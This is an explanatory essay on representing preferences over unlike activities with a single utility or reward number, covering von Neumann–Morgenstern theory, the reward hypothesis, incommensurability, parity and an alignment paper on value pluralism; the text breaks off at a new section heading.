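# Representing preferences over different kinds of activity with a single number

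## What does it mean to represent preferences with a single number?

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a real number to each of a person's options, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program receives a numerical reward at each step and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Both fields use a single scale to represent everything that somebody wants.

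Suppose someone can spend a free Saturday practising the piano (P), visiting a friend who is ill (V) or working a shift of paid overtime (O). Practising would make her a better pianist. Visiting would comfort her friend, and she may feel that she owes it to him. Overtime would earn her money. If she were choosing between two shifts that differed only in their rate of pay, she could just compare the rates, because the better shift gives her more of the same thing. P, V and O differ in kind because they are good for different reasons. An extra hour at the piano, for example, does not give her friend any more comfort.

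Modern decision theorists derive the number for each option from the person's own ranking of the options. So although a single number may seem to treat skill, friendship and money as different amounts of the same thing, it doesn't have to.

### From a ranking to a number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* roughly defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, picture a person's preferences as her answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, she reports whether she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. A preference relation is the record of these answers. We write x ≿ y if she finds x at least as good as y, x ≻ y if she strictly prefers x, and x ∼ y if she finds them equally good.

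The options need fuller descriptions than "overtime" or "piano". The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, points out that he has no general preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer, because it depends on the hour, the weather and what he is eating. So O stands for a whole state of affairs: overtime on this Saturday, at this rate of pay, with the friend alone in bed. A preference is also different from a choice. Romeo takes poison when he could have eloped with Juliet, but only because he does not know that she is alive. Hausman concludes that we can infer preferences from choices only by making assumptions about beliefs. Someone who goes to work because she wrongly thinks her friend is out of town has not shown that she prefers O to V.

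Numbers can represent her answers only if the answers are complete, meaning that for any x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x or both, and transitive, meaning that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. The preferences of a person who judges her options in several ways may not meet these conditions. Suppose she ranks the three Saturdays by enjoyment as P, V, O; by the good they do to others as V, O, P, since her shift would relieve tired colleagues; and by the effect on her bank balance as O, P, V, since the visit costs a train fare. She then prefers whichever of two options ranks higher on at least two of the three rankings. P beats V on enjoyment and money, V beats O on enjoyment and the good of others, and O beats P on the good of others and money. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, which Osborne and Rubinstein present as the Condorcet paradox. No utility function can represent them, because u(P) would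 have to exceed u(V), u(V) would have to exceed u(O), and u(O) would have to exceed u(P).

According to a well-known argument, such a circle is irrational as well as awkward. If she holds O, she should be willing to pay a small fee to swap it for V, another to swap V for P, and a third to swap P for O. She would then have O again, but would have paid three fees. Economists call someone who can be exploited in this way a money pump.

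Suppose that her answers are complete and transitive, and that she ranks P above V and V above O. Then a utility function exists. We can build one by giving each option a score equal to the number of options she ranks no higher than it, including itself. O gets 1, V gets 2 and P gets 3.

The method works for any finite set of options. Take two of them, a and b. If a ≿ b, then by transitivity a is at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as, so a's score is no lower than b's. If a ≿ b fails, completeness gives b ≻ a. Then b is at least as good as everything that a is at least as good as. It is also at least as good as itself, while a is not at least as good as b, so b's score is strictly higher. The scores therefore match the ranking exactly, including ties. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the same result slightly differently. They give the worst options the number 1, the worst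 of the remaining options the number 2, and so on until no option is left.

This kind of utility is called ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters. Applying an increasing function to a utility function leaves the ranking unchanged, so −17, −1 and 5 would represent her preferences as well as 1, 2 and 3. The wide gap between −17 and −1 does not mean that she finds overtime dreadful.

Counting doesn't work when there are infinitely many options, as when she can divide ten free hours among the three activities in any proportion. In the 1950s, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a complete and transitive ranking of these divisions has a continuous utility function if small changes in the hours never produce a sudden jump in the ranking. More precisely, for every possible day y, the set of days at least as good as y and the set of days no better than y must both be closed, which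 means that if a series of days in either set converges on some day x, then x is in that set too. The result holds wherever the options form a connected region, as these divisions do.

A weighted form of counting works here. One can list all the days on which the hours of each activity are whole numbers or ordinary fractions, and give the first a weight of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on. Any day's score, whether or not the day is on the list, is the total weight of the listed days that she ranks strictly below it. Debreu's condition guarantees that whenever she prefers x to y, some listed day falls strictly between them, so its weight counts towards x's score but not y's. Making the function continuous takes further work. A ranking that puts hours at the piano first and uses hours with the friend only to break ties violates the condition, and no utility function represents it.

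### Gambles and the size of a preference

An ordinal utility doesn't specify whether V is almost as good as P or barely better than O. The difference matters when she is unsure how her choice will turn out, since her friend may be asleep when she arrives. Decision theorists describe an uncertain prospect as a lottery, which yields one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. For example, 0.7P + 0.3O means a 70% chance of a Saturday at the piano and a 30% chance of a Saturday at work. They assume that gambling itself gives no pleasure, and they treat a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as the same as a single lottery with the same final probabilities.

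The classic treatment comes from a mathematician and an economist, von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book of the 1940s. As Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes their proposal, one attaches a number to each outcome and values an uncertain prospect by the mean of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. This mean is the prospect's expected utility. Their theorem identifies the preferences for which the procedure is correct. It rests on four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state in the following form, for all lotteries A, B and C:

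- Completeness: A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: for every probability α strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if αA + (1 − α)C ≿ αB + (1 − α)C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, there is a probability α from 0 to 1 such that αA + (1 − α)C ∼ B.

Completeness now covers lotteries as well as certain outcomes. She can be indifferent between two options, but she must be able to compare them. Bowling and colleagues contrast someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana, and so is indifferent, with someone who cannot compare justice and mercy, and so violates completeness.

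Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which of them she prefers. Suppose a coin flip decides whether she is free (heads) or her employer calls her in to work (tails). If she prefers practice to the visit, she should also prefer the plan "practise if free" to the plan "visit if free", because she works on tails under both plans, and on heads the first gives her the activity she prefers. This is a strong argument, but independence made many early readers sceptical of the theorem, and Hausman notes that people violate it and sometimes appear to do so rationally.

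Continuity requires that, for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. (This axiom concerns probabilities, unlike Debreu's condition, often also called continuity, which concerns options that lie close together.) In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify continuity as the axiom that makes one number sufficient. Without it, representing preferences may take a list of numbers in order of priority. Continuity is open to doubt in extreme cases. It requires anyone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture, to accept some gamble between the $100 and the torture in place of a sure $10, and it is hard to see why refusing every such gamble would be irrational.

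The theorem runs in both directions. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and such that the utility of every lottery equals its expected utility:

u(αA + (1 − α)B) = αu(A) + (1 − α)u(B).

The function is also nearly unique. If u represents her preferences in this way, the only other functions that do so have the form au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. So only the unit and the zero point of the scale are arbitrary.

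The Saturday shows how to find the numbers. Set u(P) = 1 and u(O) = 0, which uses up the free choice of unit and zero. Then offer her a visit for certain, or a gamble that yields P with probability α and O otherwise. At α = 0.9 she takes the gamble, and at α = 0.4 she prefers to visit her friend. Somewhere between, continuity guarantees a point at which she does not mind either way. Suppose that it lies at 0.7. Then

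u(V) = 0.7 × u(P) + 0.3 × u(O) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This procedure contains most of the theorem's proof. Continuity guarantees that every outcome between the best and the worst has a matching gamble between those two. Independence ensures that there is only one such gamble, because a higher chance of the better outcome is always preferable. It also lets her replace an outcome inside a larger lottery with its matching gamble, so every lottery reduces to a gamble between P and O. Transitivity and completeness then let her rank any two lotteries by their chances of P. Suppose she sets out to see her friend with an even chance of finding him awake, and will go to work if he is not. Replacing V in ½V + ½O with 0.7P + 0.3O gives 0.35P + 0.65O, which has a utility of 0.35. If she satisfies the axioms, she will prefer this plan to a 30% chance of P with O otherwise, and prefer a 40% chance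 of P with O otherwise to this plan.

Utility of this sort is called cardinal, and like temperature, it can be measured on different scales. If we multiply each number by 20 and add 10, P, V and O become 30, 24 and 10 instead of 1, 0.7 and 0. P's number is three times O's on the new scale, but that ratio is undefined on the old one, so it doesn't mean that P is three times as good as O, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Ratios of differences stay the same, and on both scales the step from O to V is seven-thirds of the step from V to P. Squaring the original numbers would keep the order but misrepresent her preferences. V would drop to 0.49, and the 70% gamble would then have a higher expected utility than the visit, even though she is indifferent between them.

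Writers disagree about how much to read into those differences. Hausman takes them to indicate the intensity of a preference as well as its direction. According to Quiggin, von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their utility had any normative significance. There is reason for caution, because the figure of 0.7 comes from choices between gambles and so reflects her attitude to risk as well as her feelings about the three Saturdays. A more timid person who felt the same about piano, friend and work might give up the visit only for a 90% chance of P, and her utility for V would then be 0.9. We can use the number to work out which gambles she would accept, but we need a further argument to conclude how much good the visit does her or anybody else.

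### What the number does not measure

Some of the confusion comes from the word "utility", which economists inherited from the utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham, among others, thought of utility as a sensation with a certain intensity and duration. Economists now use the word for an option's place in a ranking. In this sense utility is, in Hausman's words, "not pleasure or usefulness or anything substantive at all". The piano's higher utility therefore cannot explain why she chose it over overtime, because the higher number only records that she prefers it. The explanation lies in her reasons, which the number does not record.

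This is why a pluralist about value can accept the theorem. A pluralist holds that there are several basic goods, and typically that they are incommensurable, meaning that they share no unit of measurement. The four axioms are compatible with that, because they constrain the pattern of her preferences without prescribing any aims. Constructing u(V) = 0.7 did not require anyone to measure friendship and piano skill in the same unit. She compared whole Saturdays, for whatever reasons mattered to her, and the number was derived from those comparisons.

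Preferences in the technical sense must cover duties and commitments as well as likings. In ordinary speech, someone might say that she would prefer to practise but will go to see her friend because she promised. An economist would say that, given the promise, she prefers to go. The pluralist therefore concedes that, once all the reasons are considered, there is an overall ranking and it satisfies the axioms. Any objection she has to the theorem should be to these assumptions.

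A different worry is that the axioms may be too easy to satisfy. The person whose preferences run in a circle from P to V to O and back to P might reply that overtime in place of an ill friend is not the same option as overtime in place of the piano, since only the former leaves her feeling guilty. With four options instead of three, the circle disappears. The reply seems fair in her case, but anyone could excuse any inconsistency in the same way, and transitivity would then exclude nothing. Hausman cites the philosopher John Broome's rule that we may treat two outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. The rule stops people from excusing every inconsistency this way, but it requires a view about which differences matter before the axioms can exclude anything, and the axioms do not supply that view.

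The theorem also doesn't reveal what goes on in her head or prove how she ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says of a related theorem, by the statistician Leonard Savage, that the derived utilities need not match a person's actual desires, though a match may be the best explanation of her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that theorems of this kind cannot justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility. They seem right at least in that the theorem shows that preferences with a certain structure can be represented numerically, but gives no reason to have preferences with that structure.

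### Rewards, returns and three separate claims

So far each Saturday has counted as a single outcome. Reinforcement learning divides it into steps. At each step an agent (a person or a program) observes its situation, acts and receives a number called a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. If a morning at the piano brings a reward of 3, an afternoon with the friend 5 and a quiet dinner 1, then with γ = 0.9 the return is 3 + 4.5 + 0.81 = 8.31. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "go to the friend if he answers the phone, and otherwise practise". Because the world is uncertain, a policy amounts to a lottery over whole courses of events, and Bowling and colleagues use this to extend preferences over lotteries to policies.

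They examine the reward hypothesis of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The four axioms are not quite enough to establish this. Applied to whole histories of observations and actions, they yield a utility for each history. One can always call the change in utility at each step a reward, but the reward for this afternoon's visit may then depend on everything that came before it. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, requires a further axiom.

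The phrase "a single number" therefore covers three separate claims. The first is that a utility function exists over whole outcomes, in this case whole Saturdays. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns only this claim.

Another is that the utility of a whole Saturday is the sum of rewards for its parts. A person can satisfy all four axioms and still not fit this description. If she enjoys playing the piano in the afternoon only when she has not played that morning, no fixed reward for an hour of playing will reproduce her ranking of days.

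A further claim is that the number is a weighted sum of several objectives, such as w₁ × skill + w₂ × friendship + w₃ × money, with the same weights for every option. Someone who wants a balanced day might judge each day by the lowest of its three scores. Their ranking is complete and transitive, and the lowest score serves as a utility function, but no fixed weights will generate that ranking. So proof that nobody trades friendship for money at a constant rate would refute the weighted sum, but not the existence of a utility function over whole Saturdays.

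## Can activities that differ in kind always be ranked?

A utility function exists only if preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, one is better or the two are equally good. Many philosophers doubt that this holds when the options are good for different reasons. Their doubt often starts from the fact that skill, friendship and money share no unit of measurement, but this does not imply that nobody can rank a Saturday at the piano against a Saturday with a friend. Some pairs of options may still be impossible to rank, but showing this requires a separate argument.

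### A missing unit and a missing ranking

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side. The diagonal is still longer than the side, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) points out. Aristotle later applied the word to goods, some of which he thought too different for money to measure. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang recommends using the word only for the lack of a common measure.

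Two values, then, are incommensurable if no scale with a common unit measures both. Nobody can say, for instance, that the comfort of a visit is worth 1.4 times as much as a morning's progress at the piano. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. (Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly, because she believes in a further relation called parity, which comes up below.)

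Suppose the friend has a high fever and no medicine left, and nobody else can fetch any. The pianist is thinking of replaying a scale she already plays perfectly. No unit measures both his relief and her technique, yet going to him is obviously the better use of the next half-hour. Options can therefore be comparable even when their values are incommensurable. If one scale measured both options, they would always be comparable, because one number would be greater or the two would be equal.

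Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays argues more generally that a difference in kind is not enough to make two things incomparable. Mozart was certainly more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad painter Chang invented, even though one composed music and the other painted. Music is just as different from Michelangelo's painting as it is from Talentlessi's, so that difference alone cannot make Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable in creativity. Reducing every value to one would not guarantee a ranking either. Pleasure may be a single value, but the lazy pleasure of lying in the sun and the sharp pleasure of long-awaited good news differ in quality, and in principle that difference could leave them unranked.

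The same care is needed with justice and mercy, which Bowling and colleagues gave as an example of things somebody might be unable to compare. Chang observes in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that a state policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a parking officer's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Particular just and merciful acts may therefore be comparable even if justice and mercy in the abstract can't be compared. A utility function ranks options like these and doesn't have to rank the values behind them.

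In the same chapter, Chang argues that incommensurability undermines expected utility theory because the theory presupposes that value comes in measurable amounts. This is a good objection to reading u(V) = 0.7 as a quantity of value, but it doesn't affect von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, which needs only the person's comparisons of whole prospects.

Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, rejects the distinction. He holds that incommensurable values cannot be compared, and that claims to the contrary have caused much confusion. The feverish friend looks like a counterexample. Reiff warns that counterexamples alone cannot defeat a conceptual argument like his, since our intuitions about them may be wrong, but it is hard to believe that we are wrong about the medicine.

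### Better in what respect?

A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Chang argues that judgements of value also depend on a respect in which things are compared, which she calls the covering value. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, and apples are worse than oranges at preventing scurvy. P is better than V for musical progress and V is kinder than P, but neither fact decides which is the better way to spend this Saturday. The covering value for the choice between P and V is how good each is as a way to spend this Saturday, and skill, friendship and money all contribute to it.

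An example of Chang's shows why it matters to keep the covering value fixed. The judge of a piano competition must award a prize for musical talent to Anastice or Beatrice. If he chooses Anastice because her phrasing was more delightful, he has made an easier comparison than the one the prize requires, and Beatrice can fairly object that phrasing is only part of talent and that she may still be the more talented pianist.

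Sometimes a covering value does not apply to the things being compared. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, but only because neither can have a taste. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and thinks they are never a problem for anyone making a real choice. When people complain that comparing piano with friendship is like comparing apples with oranges, they have often not said what the comparison is for.

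Some philosophers think that values can also be ranked in the abstract, with no covering value more substantial than "goodness". On this view, human life is simply more valuable than a good meal. Chang replies with the case of an emergency room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time eating well. The doctor has not misjudged the value of life, because what matters in her choice is a balanced life as a whole, and by that standard a good meal sometimes takes priority over saving lives.

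### The small-improvement argument

If difference in kind does not show that options are incomparable, something else might. Suppose that somebody is choosing between a career in law and a career in philosophy, and that what matters is how good each would be as a career for her. Law offers financial security and philosophy offers intellectual satisfaction. After long thought she finds neither better. The argument that Chang's *Hard Choices* sets out for such cases then runs as follows:

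1. Law is neither better nor worse than philosophy.
2. Law with a slightly higher salary is better than law.
3. Law with the slightly higher salary is not better than philosophy.
4. So law and philosophy are not equally good.
5. So law is not better than philosophy, not worse, and not equally good.

The step to 4 relies on the principle that if two things are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other. Weight works the same way: if two parcels weigh the same, anything heavier than one is heavier than the other. The better-paid law career is better than the original law career but not better than the philosophy career, so the two original careers cannot be equally good.

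Every line of the argument must use the same covering value, so the rise in salary has to make law at least slightly better as a career for her. If we added a bonus unrelated to what she was comparing, the second and third lines would be true in different senses of "better", and no conclusion would follow.

The philosopher Joseph Raz made this argument famous in the 1980s with a choice between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage had already hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In the free Saturday example, someone who cannot rank practice against overtime may still be unable to rank them after her employer adds a few dollars to the overtime pay.

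If the argument succeeds, no utility function fits her judgements. A utility function gives two options the same number when neither is better, so u(law) = u(philosophy). The better-paid law career must have a higher number than law, and therefore a higher number than philosophy, although she does not think it better than philosophy.

The next section describes experiments that test whether people make these judgements. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the judgements when people do make them.

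### Ignorance

Donald Regan, whose view Chang reports, holds that of any two things, either one is better or they are exactly equal. He disputes the claim that neither of two careers is better, arguing that we are inclined to say this only when the options are very different, which is when we are most likely to misjudge them. Someone torn between law and philosophy has good grounds for saying that she does not know which is better, but none for saying that neither is. This explanation suits careers well because so much depends on things she cannot foresee, such as whether she will get on with her colleagues or still care about metaphysics at fifty.

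In reply, *Hard Choices* turns to a case where such ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a cold, tart lemon sorbet and a warm, sweet slice of apple pie to decide which tastes better to her right now, and she finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the improvement is so small that she might be mistaken about it, she can add more cream and some cinnamon. Nobody is better placed than she is to judge what tastes good to her, so it would be odd to insist that one dessert is tastier to her without her knowing it. Chang adds a weightier example, a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, where the only question is which would feel more painful to the sufferer.

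These examples make it hard to believe that ignorance explains every case. They are weaker evidence about careers, because a person has less authority over whether she would flourish as a lawyer than over the taste of a pie. Chang answers that one can be sure enough to act without knowing. People who are fairly certain that they turned off the kitchen lights do not go home to check, and someone can be equally sure that neither career is better. She also imagines a hiring committee that has read everything by two philosophers, Eunice and Janice, consulted experts, and concluded that neither is more talented. Regan could say that the committee has merely failed to find the answer. Chang replies that the more often careful people reach such conclusions, the less plausible it is that they are all wrong. This is a fair point against Regan, but it does not rule out ignorance in any particular case.

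### Vagueness

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that "better" is vague in the same way as "bald". No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and it seems neither true nor false that a man in the middle is bald. Broome holds one option fixed and varies the other. We can keep the philosophy career as it is and compare it with versions of the law career that differ only in salary, from tiny to enormous. (His own example compares an adventurous career with secure ones that have different incomes.) Law is better at the highest salaries and philosophy is better at the lowest, but there may be a range in between where neither seems better.

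Broome distinguishes two things that might be true in this range. Under hard indeterminacy, it is false that law is better and false that philosophy is better. Under soft indeterminacy, both statements are neither true nor false. The small-improvement argument needs hard indeterminacy, since it starts from the claim that neither career is better. Broome's case against it depends on what he calls the collapsing principle:

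If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

Law stops being better at the upper edge of the range. It is hard to believe that law is better at a salary of $142,617 but not at $142,616, so one would expect a fuzzy zone in which it is neither true nor false that law is better. But it is plainly false throughout that zone that philosophy is better. The collapsing principle then implies that it is true that law is better, so there can be no fuzzy zone. If there is hard indeterminacy, its edges must therefore be exact. Anyone who finds exact edges hard to believe has a reason to conclude, with Broome, that the whole range is vague.

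He defends the principle with a story about Canberra, which names each new suburb after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye is the greater but not false that Exe is. Exe then has the advantage and clearly should get the suburb. Broome reasons that if Exe so clearly deserves a prize for greatness, Exe must be the greater.

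Chang thinks the principle is plausible only for things that can be measured in a common unit. When we weigh two objects, the slightest tilt of the scales shows that one is heavier. Without a common unit, a consideration in Exe's favour need not mean that Exe is greater. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counterexamples from other philosophers make Broome's argument less convincing.

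The vagueness reading doesn't need the principle, however. Elson defends it without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, on the ground that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. This seems the better argument, because everyone already accepts that words like "kind" and "talented" have borderline cases. If borderline cases of "better" also explain the choice between law and philosophy, we don't need to posit a new relation or things that can't be compared. Chang objects that if it were vague which career is better, no fact would settle the matter and we could reasonably settle it however we liked, but choosing a career doesn't seem like that. Broome has argued that a range of vagueness can be wide and important. This answers part of her worry, since it can matter very much which career someone takes up even if it is vague which one is better.

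### Parity

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that law and philosophy must therefore be incomparable in her narrower sense, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. There may be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, called parity, which she defended in *The possibility of parity* (2002). Two things are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

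Chang imagines somebody who recognises only two relations, "better" and "worse". Faced with two identical bowls of ice cream, he would call them incomparable in taste because neither tastes better, overlooking the possibility that they are equal. Philosophers who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equal" may be overlooking a fourth relation in the same way.

Chang uses a chain of cases to show that something fills the gap. The chain starts with a law career that pays next to nothing, which is clearly worse than the philosophy career and therefore comparable with it. The salary then rises in small steps until it matches that of the original law career. Surely no such small change in a single respect could make two comparable things incomparable, so the original law career is also comparable with the philosophy career. By the small-improvement argument, it is not better, worse or equal,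 so the remaining possibility is parity.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chain argument resembles an ancient paradox. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to turn it into something else, yet if we keep going we end up calling a single grain a heap. Elson argues that "comparable with" is vague, as "heap" is, and that the chain illegitimately exploits this vagueness. Chang foresaw this kind of problem, but according to Elson her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. The objection is serious because every step of the chain relies on the same thought that misleads us about heaps.

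Another argument in her *Introduction*, which doesn't use a chain, compares Eunice with a near-twin who is slightly more proficient technically and slightly less clear as a writer. Neither is the more talented philosopher, and a small improvement to Eunice need not make her better than her near-twin, so the small-improvement pattern appears here too. But it would be absurd to say that two such similar people cannot be compared. The example is good evidence that the pattern does not prove incomparability in Chang's sense, but weaker evidence for parity, since one could equally say that it is vague which of the two is more talented.

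### Incomparability

Raz accepts the judgements as they stand. The lawyer's life is neither better nor worse than the clarinettist's, the two are not equal, and no other relation connects them. He does not have to assume that people are ignorant of how the lives compare, or add a fourth relation to the usual three. Anyone who accepts the premises of the small-improvement argument and thinks that better, worse and equal are the only relations must agree with him.

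Raz also argues from the nature of certain goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example, in which somebody offers a person a large sum to leave his spouse for a month, and the usual response is indignation. According to Raz, refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He doesn't mean that companionship is worth more. If it were, people who chose money would be acting against reason, and he thinks they have instead chosen a different kind of life.

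Chang replies that people who refuse to sell their friends appear to rank friendship far above money. If the two were incomparable, neither would be better. She also doubts that judging a friendship to be worth more than a dollar makes anyone unfit for friendship. Raz can answer the first point by repeating that it is not irrational to choose money, but the second is difficult for him. His argument also applies to only some pairs of options. On the free Saturday, it might show that the visit is incomparable with overtime, but it does not support the claim that the visit is incomparable with piano practice, since practising instead of visiting does not put a price on the friend.

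### What the readings leave of a single number

| Reading | Law and philosophy | Utility function for what is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but she cannot tell which | One exists, and she does not know it |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that law is better | Several are admissible, one for each way of making "better" precise |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | None |
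| Incomparability | No positive relation holds between them | None |

If she merely doesn't know the number, it still exists, and she can estimate it, gather evidence about it and act on probabilities.

On the vagueness reading, more evidence may not settle which career is better. Suppose there are two acceptable ways of making "better" precise. One stresses security and scores philosophy 4, law 6 and better-paid law 7. The other stresses intellectual satisfaction and scores them 8, 6 and 7. Both score better-paid law above law, so it is definitely better. They disagree about whether philosophy is better than law, so that is indeterminate. The small-improvement argument starts from the premise that law is neither better nor worse than philosophy, which is false on both scorings. A later section uses such sets of functions as a formal model.

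Parity rules out a single function because, of any two real numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each career a range of numbers is also incompatible with parity, and offers a mathematical proof. The difficulty is easy to see under the rule that one career is better than another when its whole range lies above the other's. Suppose that a slightly improved philosophy career is better than the original but not better than law, and that the better-paid law career is better than the original but not better than philosophy. The better-paid law career's range must then lie wholly above law's. If law's range reaches at least as high as philosophy's, the better-paid career's range also lies wholly above philosophy's, and the rule makes that career better than philosophy. If philosophy's range reaches higher, the same reasoning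 makes improved philosophy better than law. The ranges can therefore accommodate only one of the two small improvements.

Even when some options are incomparable, we can assign numbers so that a better option always has a higher number. For example, we could give law 1, philosophy 1.5 and better-paid law 2. But a higher number does not always mean a better career, so anyone who saw only these numbers would wrongly conclude that philosophy is better than law.

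The table concerns what is better, whereas the utility functions in the previous section represent what a person prefers, and the two can differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses one option as better than another if preferring it is rationally required, and two options as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. On this view, two people may rank philosophy and law in opposite orders without either making a mistake. If each has complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of careers, each has a utility function, even though the value of the careers does not determine it. So to show that someone has no utility function, one must show that her own preferences are incomplete.

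### From plural values to no utility function

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that fundamental values such as liberty and equality conflict, and that any political ideology built around one of them must sacrifice others. He called such values incommensurable. Chang takes him to have meant that they are incompatible, meaning that nobody can realise all of them fully. For example, a judge cannot both punish a criminal, as justice may require, and forgive him out of mercy. Knowing that a spouse has been unfaithful may make someone unhappy. Such conflicts do not rule out a complete ranking. The pianist cannot spend the whole of Saturday both practising and visiting her friend, but she may still be quite sure which she prefers.

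The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson comes closer to claiming incomparability. She thinks that calling something good amounts, roughly, to calling it rational to value, and that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if it serves no practical purpose. Ranking every work of art, for example, would be pointless in her view, and on a leisurely Sunday afternoon it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods. She also argues that somebody who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what she owed to each person rather than compare their worth. Chang objects that people sometimes do need to make the comparisons that Anderson calls pointless, and that whims cover only a small range of choices. Anderson's examples also don't show that people lack preferences. A person who decides by asking what she owes to her mother and her friend may still end up with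 a firm preference between the two options.

Berlin's pluralism has recently entered the literature on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed formal object, such as a reward function, is enough to keep advanced systems aligned. The argument rests partly on Berlin, who, in Spizzirri's reading, denies that any common measure could rank liberty, equality, justice, mercy and other values. Spizzirri argues that a utility function orders all states by giving each a real number, but "Value pluralism denies that such an ordering exists". Spizzirri concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

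The conclusion follows if human judgements contain gaps in the ordering of outcomes. But the lack of a common measure for values does not show that such gaps exist. Somebody may value skill, friendship and money, have no unit for all three, and still rank every way she could spend a Saturday. Spizzirri therefore needs the further premise that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Options that are on a par count as incomparable in this sense. One could define pluralism to include this premise, but that version of pluralism would need a defence that Berlin's conflicts between values do not provide.

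Spizzirri gives the example of a content moderation system that has to balance freedom of expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Spizzirri rightly observes that no set of weights resolves every conflict without sacrificing something that matters. But a decision can be clearly right and still involve a loss that nothing makes up for. Someone who turns down a thrilling job in a distant city to stay near her friends may have chosen correctly and still have good reason for regret. Such a sacrifice shows that one value does not replace another, but one option may still have been better.

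In saying that there are no correct weights, Spizzirri rejects the claim that utility is a weighted sum of several objectives. That claim may well be false of most people, but a ranking does not require fixed weights. The philosopher Henry Richardson describes a view on which every particular conflict of values has a true answer, although no single value supplies all the answers. If those answers never form a cycle, they can still produce a complete ranking. Spizzirri is right to worry that answers that vary with the context might violate transitivity, as the majority ranking of the three Saturdays did, but they do not have to.

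The paper makes a stronger point about assistance games, a framework in which an AI system treats a person's utility function as unknown and tries to learn it by interacting with her. Such a system can represent uncertainty about which utility function she has, but not the possibility that she has none, because the framework assumes that one exists. In effect, it applies the ignorance reading to every hard choice. The small-improvement argument gives some reason to doubt that she has a utility function, at least if she judges, after careful thought, that neither career is better and that a small rise in pay would not change her mind.

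## What do people do when asked to compare unlike things?

Whether someone's preferences are complete is partly a question for experiment, but most experiments can't answer it because participants have to pick one of the options. A person who cannot rank piano practice against overtime will still pick one, and her answers will look complete. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who came across two attractive encyclopaedias in a bookshop. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there, but he found it hard to choose between them and bought neither, whereas an experiment that made him choose would have recorded a preference.

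### Letting people answer "I don't know"

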